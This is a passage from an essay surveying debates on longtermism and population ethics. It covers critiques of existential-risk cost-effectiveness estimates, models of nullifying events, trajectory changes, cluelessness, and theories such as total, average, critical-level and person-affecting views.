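One claim Thorstad criticizes is Bostrom's estimate for a future in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one part in a hundred million would be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that this has to mean the risk over the entire billion years. If the risk is the same every century, it must fall to about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long. Thorstad is right that a reduction that sounds tiny can be large. But if the danger ends after this century, reducing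 this century's risk reduces the total risk by nearly as much, so the dispute depends on whether the danger is temporary, as the time of perils hypothesis holds.

His second target is an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. They imagine spending $250 billion to cut that risk by 1%, and assume that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for the next million years. At the most favourable end of their range, this saves a year of life for about 13 cents. But preventing a plague does not prevent a nuclear war, so Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century. He also assumes that the money reduces biological risk only in this century. The cost rises to $250 per year of life, compared with about $100 for good global health programmes. If total risk is 1% per century instead, the cost is $50 or less and the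 biosecurity spending is again more cost-effective.

The value of removing the risk from AI would likewise depend on how dangerous everything else was, even if everyone agreed that AI was the largest risk. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives corresponds to a constant total risk of 0.01% per century. The estimate would fall to 10¹² if the risk were 1% per century, and to 40 billion if it were 20%.

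The third mistake is to confuse how many people a place could support with how many will live there, a point Geruso and Spears make about falling fertility. Thorstad adds that software minds could be an exception, because someone could program them to value expansion. Longtermists who want the largest possible population might then have to put the safety of digital minds ahead of the safety of humans, an implication he leaves readers to judge.

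### How long a difference lasts

Tarsney asks how long preventing our extinction would continue to make a difference, which is a more general question than how long humanity will survive. Suppose that if humans died out, another intelligent species would evolve a few million years later. From then on, there would be a civilisation whether or not we had prevented our extinction. Tarsney calls events like this, along with later extinctions, "nullifying events". If they happen at a rate of r per year, the probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

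The number of people who benefit might grow in the meantime. Tarsney imagines that civilisation eventually spreads from Earth in every direction at a constant speed. The volume it occupies, and so roughly the number of stars it reaches, grows with the cube of time. The value of a project to reduce existential risk is then

gain = p × ∫ [E + S × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the project raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. E is the yearly value of life on Earth, S is the yearly value of life around each star other than the Sun, and n(t) is the number of those stars that people have reached by time t. He adds up the value of every year, starting a thousand years from now and ending when the last stars burn out.

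Tarsney estimates p by supposing that if all of humanity spent the next thousand years working only on survival, it could raise its chances by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that work, so he sets p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this is much too low, because the first efforts should achieve more than the average, but he wants his assumptions to be unfavorable to longtermism. The alternative is to spend the money on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life in total.

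Thorstad reports that, with 300 million people around each star and expansion at a tenth of the speed of light, the project to reduce existential risk does better if nullifying events happen at a rate below about 1.34% per century. But Thorstad thinks settlers would fill each planet before moving on. If filling a planet takes a thousand years and the next star is five light years away, expansion is twenty times slower and the threshold drops to 0.145% per century.

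These thresholds change less than one might expect because the gain is so sensitive to r. While people are still spreading through our galaxy, the gain is roughly proportional to the cube of their speed divided by the fourth power of r. Travelling twenty times more slowly cuts the gain by a factor of 8,000, but a risk about ten times lower would offset that loss.

Thorstad observes that many writers put the risk above 1.34% per century. But their estimates are mostly for this century, and Tarsney's r applies from a thousand years from now, when the time of perils could be long over. Tarsney keeps r constant partly because that assumption is less favourable to longtermists.

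He concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if we are willing to act on minuscule chances of enormous payoffs. For example, a star that powered computers running conscious minds could support more than a quadrillion times as many lives as in the 300-million case. Giving that possibility a one-in-a-billion chance would raise the expected value of each star more than a millionfold. But if we refuse to rely on such chances, some plausible beliefs about the world, including a fairly high r, make the health programme the better choice.

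### Whether extinction is special

Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and a war that kills 99%. That assumes the survivors would eventually rebuild. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question this in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, where they find that preventing extinction isn't uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. According to Thorstad, they conclude that wars and famines in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by a hundredth to a tenth as much as extinction would.

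How a disaster affects the number of future lives depends on what limits the population. Suppose a disaster kills half of us. If food and land limit the population, the survivors have room to grow, and after a few centuries there are as many people as there would have been anyway. If the population depends instead on how many children people want, half as many people have half as many children, and every later generation is also half the size it would have been, so half of all future lives are lost.

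If this second case held exactly, Parfit's ranking would be reversed. The war that killed 99% of people would already have eliminated 99% of the future, and killing the remaining 1% would add comparatively little to the loss. An AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity before people regained control would be a setback of a few generations in the first case, but would prevent a tenth of all future lives in the second.

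Neither case is likely to hold for a million years. Before industrialisation, resources mostly limited population, but today people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could feed. Still, fertility might change over thousands of years, or crowding might eventually matter again, and then the disaster's effect on population size would gradually fade. Extinction is the only loss that rules out recovery on every model. Alexandrie and Eden give a reason to care much more about smaller catastrophes, and perhaps about birth rates, without denying that extinction is worse.

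### How good survival would be

So far, each extra century has counted as good. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Better Futures* (2025) that longtermists have thought too much about whether we survive and too little about how well things go if we do. They treat the expected value of the future as a product:

expected value = chance of survival × value of the future if we survive

The second factor is the value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best future we could feasibly achieve. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and survival would bring a future 10% as good as the best. The expected value is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. Removing the whole 20% risk would raise it to 10%. So would leaving the risk alone and raising the value of survival from 10% to 12.5%, since 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%.

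In this example, there is also far more room to improve quality than the chance of survival. Making survival certain would raise the expected value by only a quarter, while raising quality from 10% to 100% would multiply it by ten.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a future with no war, disease or poverty could lose most of its possible value through a single serious moral mistake, so they treat value as a product of several factors. Suppose that five things matter, such as how a society treats digital minds and how it uses the resources of space, and that a society scores 63% on each. Multiplying the scores gives about 10% of the possible value, while averaging them would give 63%.

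The conclusion depends heavily on whether different kinds of value multiply or add. Multiplication makes sense when one failure spoils everything else, as when a rich society keeps most of its members as slaves. It is less convincing when the failure is a missed opportunity. A peaceful civilisation that never settled a second galaxy might achieve only a tiny fraction of the best possible total value, but many people would still think it had done very well.

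### Futures worse than nothing

A future could also be worse than extinction. If the best future is worth 100 and extinction 0, suppose that survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 10 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth −20. Survival is then worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, so removing a 20% risk of extinction gains only 0.2. If we left that risk alone but shifted one percentage point of the probability given survival from the bad future to the good one, we would gain 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

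People with suffering-focused views give suffering more weight than happiness. If they give the bad future double weight, survival is worth 7 − 12 = −5 on average, so preventing extinction makes things worse in expectation. Most of them would rather work to prevent the worst futures. A reader who weighs happiness and suffering equally can share that priority if the bad futures are likely or severe enough.

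Animals could make the balance worse. Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue in their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* that longtermists have concentrated on people and neglected animals, which may exist in huge numbers and are likely to suffer. If our descendants took factory farming to other planets, the future might be terrible overall even if it was wonderful for them. But human extinction would end factory farming and leave wild animals to live and die as they do now, with nobody to help them. We can't tell just from the fact that animals suffer whether human survival would increase or reduce their suffering.

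Thorstad's result also doesn't cover catastrophes that cause lasting misery. He treats all catastrophes as extinction and expects that including other kinds would not make reducing risk more important. That is reasonable if the other kinds just leave little of value behind. But suppose a hostile AI regime lasts 10,000 centuries and makes each one as bad as an ordinary century is good. If an ordinary century is worth v, the regime does 10,000v of harm, and lowering its chance by one percentage point gains about 100v. This is true even if humans would otherwise have survived only a few more centuries. A future that short limits the loss from extinction, but the harm from the regime depends on how long the regime lasts.

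### Other ways to change the future

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, compares the prevention of catastrophe with other ways of helping. He pictures history as a curve whose height is the value of everything happening at a given time. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, and he works out how much area each kind of change adds:

| Change | Value added |
|---|---|
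| Advancement: everything happens d years earlier | (final − present yearly value) × d |
| Gain: every year improves by a fixed amount g | g × duration |
| Speed-up: history runs k times as fast | (final − average yearly value) × (1 − 1/k) × duration |
| Enhancement: every year improves by a fraction e | e × average yearly value × duration |
| Reducing a near-term existential risk: the chance of survival rises by a fraction s | s × average yearly value × duration |

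The table assumes that the end date of humanity's future stays the same. In the last row, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% makes s equal to 1/80, or 1.25%.

A longer future doesn't by itself make bringing progress forward more valuable. If we reach every stage a year early, we skip one year at today's level and get one more at the final level, whether history lasts a million years or a billion. If it lasts a million years, mostly at a high and steady level, a year's advancement is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks that increase in the chance of survival would be much easier to achieve.

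Progress may also bring humanity's end closer. If dangerous technology will eventually destroy us, reaching it a year earlier means losing a year, and Ord finds that moving everything forward would then make the future worse. He argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that we know too little about how humanity will end to say whether general progress is good for the long term. It would be safer to speed up some kinds of progress relative to others, such as defensive technology relative to weapons.

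The same formula gives the value of an enhancement and of a reduction in near-term risk, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's two improvements are equally valuable, each multiplying the value of the future by 1.25. However, Ord warns that an improvement only counts in full if it would never have happened without us. People invented farming independently in at least five places, so whoever did it first probably only made it happen sooner. If later generations would have found the better values anyway after 1% of the future had passed, adopting them now gains only about a hundredth of the value given by the formula.

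Preventing extinction makes a lasting difference because extinction would leave nobody to put things right later. Improving values makes a lasting difference only if those values are then locked in. Superintelligence might lock them in, so people who expect this to happen early have a strong reason to work on which values get locked in as well as on survival. If values will stay open to change, survival deserves more of the attention, since it gives later generations the chance to improve everything else.

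### Whether we can foresee the effects

All these calculations assume that we know which actions help. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have almost no idea what the total consequences of our actions will be, because even small acts affect who is born and what their descendants do. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Thorstad gives the example of driving down a street. You might run over the future founder of a world government, or her main opponent, and that government might have been good or bad.

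Greaves replied in 2016 that many such possibilities cancel out. You have no more reason to think that driving will kill the founder than that staying at home will. She was more worried about cases in which we have real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Some AI safety research raises this problem. Making AI obey its owner reduces the risk of takeover, but it could also help a dictator lock in his rule, and it might lead companies to release powerful systems sooner because the systems seem safer.

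Tarsney cites Philip Tetlock's studies, in which the accuracy of political experts' forecasts declined towards chance as they looked about five years ahead, though it remained better than chance. No comparable data exist for predictions more than a century ahead. Tarsney thinks our problem is ignorance rather than lack of power, because someone who knew the exact odds of every outcome could write a book telling the right people what to do, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to make them listen.

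Longtermists answer that we don't need to predict the distant future in detail. A doctor can know that a vaccine makes a child more likely to reach eighty without knowing what job she will have. Likewise, we can try to prevent an extinction that might happen in the next few decades, knowing it would be permanent. This is a good reply about extinction if the future would be worth having. It works less well for efforts to improve institutions or values, because we also have to predict that the improvement will last.

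Thorstad thinks we face another form of cluelessness, because if well-known calculations left out background risk and population decline, they have probably left out other important factors too. He is surely right, but the omissions may not all bias the estimates in the same direction. His own models leave out the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, which would make averting a catastrophe far more valuable. Missing factors should make us less confident in any estimate, but they are not necessarily a reason to lower it.

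Mogensen raised a harder problem in 2021. The evidence may sometimes support only a range of probabilities. Suppose that an AI safety project is expected to do five units of good on some reasonable probabilities and two units of harm on others. Under a permissive rule, you may choose any option unless another does better on every reasonable probability, so you may either fund the project or do nothing. Tarsney's model doesn't resolve this because he assumes exact probabilities.

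We can't foresee the distant effects of buying mosquito nets either. We know what nets do in the near term, but a child saved from malaria may have thousands of descendants, who will affect the economy, the climate and politics for as long as humanity lasts. To prefer nets on grounds of cluelessness, a donor must either count only the near-term effects or have some reason to think that the distant effects of nets cancel out while those of AI safety work do not.

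## Theories that rank outcomes by how many people live and how well

The calculations so far have mostly relied on the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Other theories combine the number of people and their quality of life differently. Some imply that survival is good but the size of the future hardly matters, and others that survival can make the world worse.

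### Five formulas and one example

Let n be the number of people who ever live and a their average welfare. A life at zero is neither worth living nor worse than no life. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, set out most of the leading theories formally. In simpler notation:

- Total view: value = n × a.
- Average view: value = a.
- Critical-level view: value = n × (a − c). Adding a person improves the outcome only if her welfare is above the critical level c.
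- Critical-range view: there is a range of critical levels, and one outcome is better than another only if n × (a − c) is higher for every c in the range. If some levels favour one outcome and some the other, neither is better, and they aren't equally good either.
- Variable-value view: value = a × g(n), where g(n) grows more and more slowly towards a ceiling. One simple choice is g(n) = kn/(n + k), which is close to n while n is much smaller than k, and never exceeds k.

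Suppose that if humanity dies out now, 10¹¹ people will have lived, at an average welfare of 8. Survival would add 10¹⁴ people, the restricted estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use. The table shows how adding these people changes the value of the outcome if their welfare is 10, slightly above the average so far, and if it is 6. It uses a critical level of 12, a critical range from 0 to 9, and a k of 10¹².

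| Theory | New lives at 10 | New lives at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Rises by 10¹⁵ | Rises by 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Average | Rises from 8 to almost 10 | Falls from 8 to about 6 |
| Critical level | Falls by 2 × 10¹⁴ | Falls by 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Critical range | Better, by at least 10¹⁴ at every level in the range | Neither better nor worse: a gain of 6 × 10¹⁴ at one end, a loss of 3 × 10¹⁴ at the other |
| Variable value | Rises about 14-fold | Rises about 8-fold |

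On the average view, it matters whether future people live better than their predecessors, but hardly matters how many there are. Whether 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ future people live at welfare 10, the overall average is almost 10. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion existing people at welfare 1. On the average view, raising them all to 2 is better than adding any number of people at 1.5. A longtermist who accepted this view could still want humanity to survive, but could no longer use the argument from astronomical numbers.

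With a critical level of 12, the number of people matters as much as on the total view, but it counts against survival. This level is very demanding, since it implies that the average life so far has made the world worse. With a critical level of 5, survival would be a large improvement in both columns.

The variable-value result depends on k. If k is below about 33 billion, the people who have already lived account for most of the value that population size can add, and a future at welfare 6 makes things worse.

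### The Repugnant Conclusion

Some critics reject the total view because it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. For example, ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total of 10¹², while ten trillion people at 0.2 have a total of 2 × 10¹², so the second population is better on the total view. Parfit later imagined the people in the larger population as never suffering, but having nothing except "muzak and potatoes".

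Rejecting the total view doesn't necessarily avoid the conclusion, because Parfit reached it by another argument. That argument uses what he called mere addition, which means adding people whose lives are worth living without affecting anyone else. Here is a slightly stronger version of it.

In outcome A, ten billion people live at a welfare level of 100. In A+, the same people are slightly better off, at 101, and another ten billion people live at 1. Everyone in A has gained, and the extra people have lives worth living, so A+ seems better than A. In B, all twenty billion live at 52. B contains the same people as A+, but welfare is equal and the average is higher (52 instead of 51), so B seems better than A+. It follows that B is better than A, even though its people live about half as well.

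We can then start again from B. If we change welfare by the same proportions each time, ten rounds give about ten trillion people at a welfare level of 0.14.

Hardly anyone wants to deny that B is better than A+. The average view instead ranks A+ below A, because the average falls from 100 to 51. Any critical-level view with a level above 2 also ranks A+ below A. With a critical range from 0 to 9, A+ is neither better nor worse than A, which also blocks the argument. The drawback of all three replies is that they deny that it is an improvement to benefit everyone who exists and add people whose lives are worth living.

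### What an impossibility theorem shows

Several philosophers have proved that no theory can avoid every such cost. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius published one of the best-known theorems in 2000. Roughly, no theory that ranks every pair of populations by welfare can satisfy all six of these conditions:

1. If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
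2. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a greater number who are worse off still.
3. For some number n, adding n people with excellent lives and one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing is at least as good as adding n + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.
4. The Repugnant Conclusion is false.
5. It is never better to add people with lives worse than nothing than to add people with lives worth living, if nobody else is affected.
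6. A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

The total view fails the fourth condition, and the average view fails the fifth. In a world of 100 billion people at welfare 8, adding one person in agony at −10 lowers the average less than adding a hundred people at 7. A view with a critical level of 12 does no better, since it ranks a trillion people at welfare 10 below ten billion people at −100.

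The critical range from 0 to 9 satisfies all six. This is possible because the theorem covers only theories that rank every pair of populations, and the critical range leaves some pairs unranked.

### Whether a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion

Twenty-nine philosophers and economists, including Greaves, MacAskill, Ord and Beckstead, published a joint statement on how much the Repugnant Conclusion should matter, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021). They hold that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They add that the paradoxes give no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties also matter and may be decisive. They don't endorse the Repugnant Conclusion or the total view.

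The signatories agree for different reasons. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion, because people can't picture huge numbers, may imagine themselves in the smaller, happier population, and may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Others treat the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion, or doubt that anyone will ever face such a choice. The statement also cites Parfit, who decided late in his career that we can't reject strong arguments merely by calling their conclusions implausible.

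The claim that an adequate theory may imply the Repugnant Conclusion goes too far. Parfit's warning applies to both sides, since the steps from A to B also rest on how plausible they seem. The intuition against the conclusion also doesn't depend on picturing ten trillion people. Many of us would choose eighty years of love, work and discovery over any length of time as a mildly contented oyster, because we think the oyster's life lacks something that more of it can't supply. We might be wrong about that, but not because we added up the value incorrectly.

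Longtermists also take a risk if they assume that the choice will never arise. A civilisation that ran minds as software could use the same energy for a few rich lives or a great many minimal ones. On the total view, it might have to fill the galaxy with the minimal ones.

It would be better to keep the requirement and allow that some populations can't be ranked, though this is also hard to accept. Suppose that if humanity survived, future people would have welfare 6, but survival would lower the welfare of each of the eight billion people alive today by seven units. On the critical range from 0 to 9, survival would still be no worse than painless extinction, because at the bottom of the range the new lives more than make up for the loss. But refusing to rank two outcomes is easier to accept than ranking ten trillion barely contented people above ten billion flourishing ones.

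For longtermism, this would mean that survival is clearly better only if future people live well enough. Lives merely worth living would not make it clearly better, however many there were.

### The average view in a crowded universe

The worked example counted only humans. An average over everyone who ever lives should also include animals, if they have welfare, and any aliens. Tarsney and Thomas show that including them changes the average view a great deal.

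Suppose a background population of m beings, with average welfare z, exists whatever we do. Adding n people with average welfare a changes the overall average by

change = n × (a − z) / (n + m)

If m is enormous, the denominator is almost the same whatever we choose, so ranking our options by the average amounts to ranking them by n × (a − z). This is the critical-level formula with z as the critical level. Variable-value views converge on the same formula, and many egalitarian views converge on views that add up people's welfare but give extra weight to the worst off.

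The background population is certainly large. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives

10¹¹ × 0.1 × 6.6 × 10⁷ = 6.6 × 10¹⁷

past mammals. A similar estimate for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

In the worked example, survival at welfare 6 lowered the average from 8 to about 6. If we add 10²⁰ animals with an average welfare of zero, the overall average without a future is 0.000000008. Adding 10¹⁴ future people at welfare 6 raises it about 750 times, to 0.000006. The average view now favours survival, even though the people and their welfare are the same as before.

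Tarsney and Thomas also work out how much the present generation should sacrifice to reduce the risk of catastrophe. They assume ten billion people at welfare 1, a possible future of 10¹⁷ people at 2, a 50% risk, and a background average of zero. From their results we can calculate how large a cut in the risk would justify giving up 1% of everyone's present welfare:

| Theory | Background population | Cut in risk that justifies the sacrifice |
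|---|---|---|
| Average | None | Half a percentage point |
| Average | 10¹³ | 1 in 400,000 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 1 in 2 billion |
| Total | Any | 1 in 2 billion |

The figure of 10¹³ comes from weighting past mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, for readers who think a mouse should count for much less than a human. Even with this smaller background, avoiding catastrophe is about 2,000 times as important as it would be with no background. However, the size of the future no longer matters at that point, because the future is much larger than the background.

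A defender of the average view might count only those whom our choices could still affect, which leaves out the dinosaurs. But then people who share this theory can work against each other. Suppose Anna can create either a person with welfare 0 who will die before Ben makes his choice, or a person at −1 who will live after it. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Anna creates the person at 0, Ben ignores him and creates the one at 6. If she creates the person at −1, Ben creates the three at 5, because they raise the average more. Anna therefore creates the person at −1, since this gives her an average of 3.5 instead of 3. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

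The convergence result makes the longtermist conclusion less dependent on the total view, but it doesn't make the average view more attractive. If most animals have lives slightly worse than nothing, as some researchers believe, the critical level is slightly negative, and on the average view adding people with mildly miserable lives would improve the world. If the universe contains vast alien civilisations that live much better than we ever will, then on the same view our survival would make the universe worse. We know almost nothing about whether such civilisations exist, and it seems absurd that the case for preventing human extinction should depend on them.

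The average view also loses the advantage that made it appealing, which was avoiding conclusions like the following. If there is a large enough background population with welfare at zero, the view implies that adding enough people with lives barely worth living is better than adding ten billion flourishing people. The critical-range view doesn't have this problem, because its ranking of two options doesn't depend on who else exists.

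Some theories, such as geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, do not converge on a view that adds up welfare. This theory gives each person less weight the better off they are compared with everyone else. With a large background population, it can imply that adding one excellent life, just below the best that already exist, does harm that no number of even better lives could outweigh. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and think it seems crazy.

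### Catastrophes that don't reduce the population

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may depend on a controversial population axiology. They think the case for preventing an AI takeover depends less on such a theory, because a large population might exist with or without a takeover, and preventing one would then affect only how well that population lives.

All five formulas favor keeping human control if the population is the same size either way. Suppose 10¹⁴ people will follow us, at welfare 10 if humans keep control and at 2 under a hostile AI. On the total view, keeping control gains 8 × 10¹⁴. The critical-level view gives the same gain at any critical level c, because c cancels out. The critical-range view therefore agrees. The average and variable-value views also favor keeping control.

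But the populations may well differ in size, because a ruling AI might settle the stars. Suppose it creates ten times as many beings as we would have, all at welfare 2. Their total welfare is 2 × 10¹⁵, twice that of the human future, so the total view, which longtermists use most often, favours the takeover. The average view, the variable-value view and a critical level of 12 still favour human control, while the critical range from 0 to 9 ranks neither future above the other.

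On the total view, the takeover is again bad if the AI's subjects have lives worse than nothing, and the more subjects there are, the worse it is. So the argument against takeover is strongest when the takeover would cause misery on a large scale, and weaker when the AI would create many lives that are mediocre but worth living.

### Animals, brief lives and higher goods

Human survival also affects how many animals live. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), Mogensen explores what this means for several theories. Part of that report became his chapter "Would a World Without Us Be Worse?" in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

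Mogensen cites evidence that the numbers of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% per species over about forty years. If wild animals have lives barely worth living, replacing them with a much smaller human population looks like the Repugnant Conclusion in reverse. On the total view, the animals might be the better population, so human extinction might be an improvement. This depends on how many animals we displace over the long run. Our descendants might instead save all wild animals by protecting life on Earth when the Sun becomes too bright in about a billion years.

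A positive critical level has nearly the opposite effect. Most wild animals die young, and their lives, even if worth living, probably fall below any level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The world would then be better without them, and wiping them out would count in humanity's favour. Some supporters of critical levels give simpler species a lower one. But if the level for ants is zero, the Repugnant Conclusion returns, because some vast number of barely contented ants is better than any human population.

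The same problem could affect digital people. Mogensen describes the economist Robin Hanson's scenario in which copied human minds do most of the work in the economy. Many are "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to finish one task. If each spur counts as a separate person, its lifetime welfare would probably be far below any critical level meant for humans. An economy with trillions of spurs could then be a disaster even if every one enjoyed its work. If a spur is only an episode in the life of the person it was copied from, the problem disappears. Estimates of the number of future digital lives therefore depend on how we count people as well as on computing power.

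Mogensen also considers a version of the total view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It gives each life two scores, one for higher goods, such as autonomy and scientific understanding, and one for simple pleasures and pains. We add up each score across the population and compare the totals for higher goods first, using the other totals only to break ties. No number of lives with only simple pleasures can then outweigh a population rich in higher goods.

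This version also weakens one argument for extinction. Farmers in the United States raised almost nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and many people think those chickens had lives worse than nothing. If their lives were only slightly worse than nothing and involved no loss of higher goods, the best human lives could outweigh any number of them. But a single human life with enough understanding and autonomy could also outweigh a trillion mildly miserable chicken lives that it required, which seems far too convenient for humans.

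## Views on which creating happy people is no improvement

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Many people agree with him. If he is right, the enormous numbers of future people in longtermist calculations may add nothing to the case against extinction.

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this thought the intuition of neutrality. He finds it attractive himself and shows how much we rely on it. When a government makes its roads safer, the people it saves will have children and grandchildren. These descendants will have far more welfare between them than the people saved, but economists almost never count it when they value road safety. A shortage of resources doesn't explain this omission, because anyone we keep alive also uses resources, and we spend a great deal on keeping people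 alive.

### Narrow and wide views

Person-affecting views are the usual home of Narveson's thought. On a narrow view, we compare how each particular person fares under each option. If somebody would have a good life under one option and never exist under the other, her happiness is no reason to choose the first. On a wide view, it also counts in an option's favour that the people who live are better off, even if they are different people. Extra happy people still count for nothing. (Parfit used "wide" for another view, on which creating someone can benefit her. That view does give us a reason to create happy people.)

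Supporters of both views usually accept the procreation asymmetry, the claim that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones for their own sake. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, illustrates the first half with a button that would create Zeke, a man whose life would consist of 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Pressing it would neither help nor harm anyone else, but it is clearly wrong because of what Zeke's life would be like for him.

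A case in which nobody is harmed shows most clearly what these views imply about extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a world whose inhabitants all strongly prefer not to have children and are no worse off for having none. Humanity ends when the last of them dies, without the violence, frustrated preferences or lack of consent that we normally associate with extinction. On the total view, the loss is just as great as in any other extinction. On both the narrow and the wide view, there is nothing to regret, and the outcome may even be welcome if some future lives would have been miserable.

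Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends the value of future lives, finds the narrow view hard to believe. He points out that it recommends sterilising ourselves and burning through the planet's resources if that would make us happier, even if our descendants would otherwise have built a utopia.

### The non-identity problem

Parfit described a community that must choose between depleting its resources and conserving them. If it chooses depletion, people will live slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. But the choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations, nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

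Suppose that the people in the poorer centuries still have lives worth living. Depletion isn't worse for them, since they would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources, and it is better for the people alive now. So on the narrow view the community should deplete its resources. Most of us think that is wrong, and this conflict is known as the non-identity problem.

*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) gives a small-scale example. Adam, who represents the present generation, can make himself somewhat worse off so that three other people with good lives exist instead of Eve, Cain and Abel, whose lives would be only slightly good. On the narrow view he shouldn't, because he would be worse off and Eve, Cain and Abel would have no complaint about being created, but on the wide view he should. If Eve, Cain and Abel would have slightly bad lives,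 even a narrow view can favour creating the other three instead, since Eve, Cain and Abel would each have a complaint about being created.

Most attempts to improve the far future change who will live in it. The narrow view therefore rules out much more than the argument from extinction. On this view, it also doesn't matter whether distant generations have wonderful lives or merely tolerable ones, unless we can affect that without changing who they are. The wide view avoids this implication, which is a strong reason to prefer it.

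### Why neutral can't mean equally good

Broome's main argument is about how good outcomes are, regardless of anyone's duties. In outcome A, four people exist. In outcome B, the same four people are just as well off, and a fifth person exists at welfare 6. Outcome C is the same as B except that the fifth person is at welfare 3.

Suppose that adding someone at either level is neutral, meaning that the result is exactly as good as before. Then B is as good as A, and A is as good as C, so B is as good as C. But B is better than C, because it is better for the fifth person and the same for everyone else.

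If neutral means equally good, then at most one level of welfare can be neutral. Adding a person above that level improves the world, and adding one below it makes the world worse. This is again a critical-level view, on which a large future population can have enormous value. Narveson's thought was about ordinary good lives in general, which vary in welfare, so a single neutral level doesn't capture it.

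Defenders can reply that "neither better nor worse" needn't mean "equally good". Broome illustrates the difference with Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother in France and joining the Free French forces in Britain. Perhaps neither option was better, but they weren't equal either, because the values were too different to weigh precisely. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. On the critical-range view, adding a person whose welfare falls within some range gives an outcome incommensurable with the original, so B can be better than C while neither is better or worse than A.

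But Broome finds that neutrality of this kind is "greedy". Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, uses an example from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz to show what he means:

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | Never exists |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | Never exists |

E only adds a neutral life to D, so E is not worse than D. F is better than E because it has more total welfare, distributed equally, so F isn't worse than D either. Yet F differs from D only in that the second person is worse off, which is bad, and that someone has been added, which was supposed to be neutral. Together, these changes would seem to make F worse than D.

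In the same way, gains can fail to make an outcome better. F only adds a neutral life to G, so it isn't better than G. E is worse than F, so E can't be better than G either, even though the second person is better off in E and the third has a life worth living.

Broome applies this to climate change. He expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people, which seems enough to make it a disaster. It will also raise or lower the population, and he expects that change to continue through every later generation. With greedy neutrality, this change would probably cancel the badness of the deaths, making global warming neither good nor bad. The same would be true of almost any policy, since even taxes affect how many children people have. Broome thinks this is absurd and gives up the intuition, at least as a claim about goodness. He suggests it may still be true as a claim about responsibility,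 so that a couple who could improve the world by having a child do nothing wrong if they don't.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, is willing to accept greediness. On his account, two outcomes are incommensurable when more than one preference between them is permissible. If one reasonable person may prefer the world with the extra life and another the world without it, we shouldn't expect the extra life to count as zero in a sum. This makes greediness much less mysterious, but it doesn't help anyone who wanted neutrality so that they could ignore population. Mogensen thinks the arguments against building neutrality into a theory of goodness are extremely strong.

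### Peace, near-extinction and extinction

Opponents of longtermism have used neutrality to defend the common-sense view of Parfit's three outcomes. In 2022, the philosopher Kieran Setiya argued in Boston Review that extra lives don't by themselves make the world better, so small risks of extinction don't outweigh everything else. On his view, the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people can be greater than the difference between that war and extinction.

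Steele agrees that neutrality blocks Parfit's ranking of the two gaps, because the war and extinction are probably incommensurable. But she argues that peace and extinction are probably incommensurable too, which is much harder to accept.

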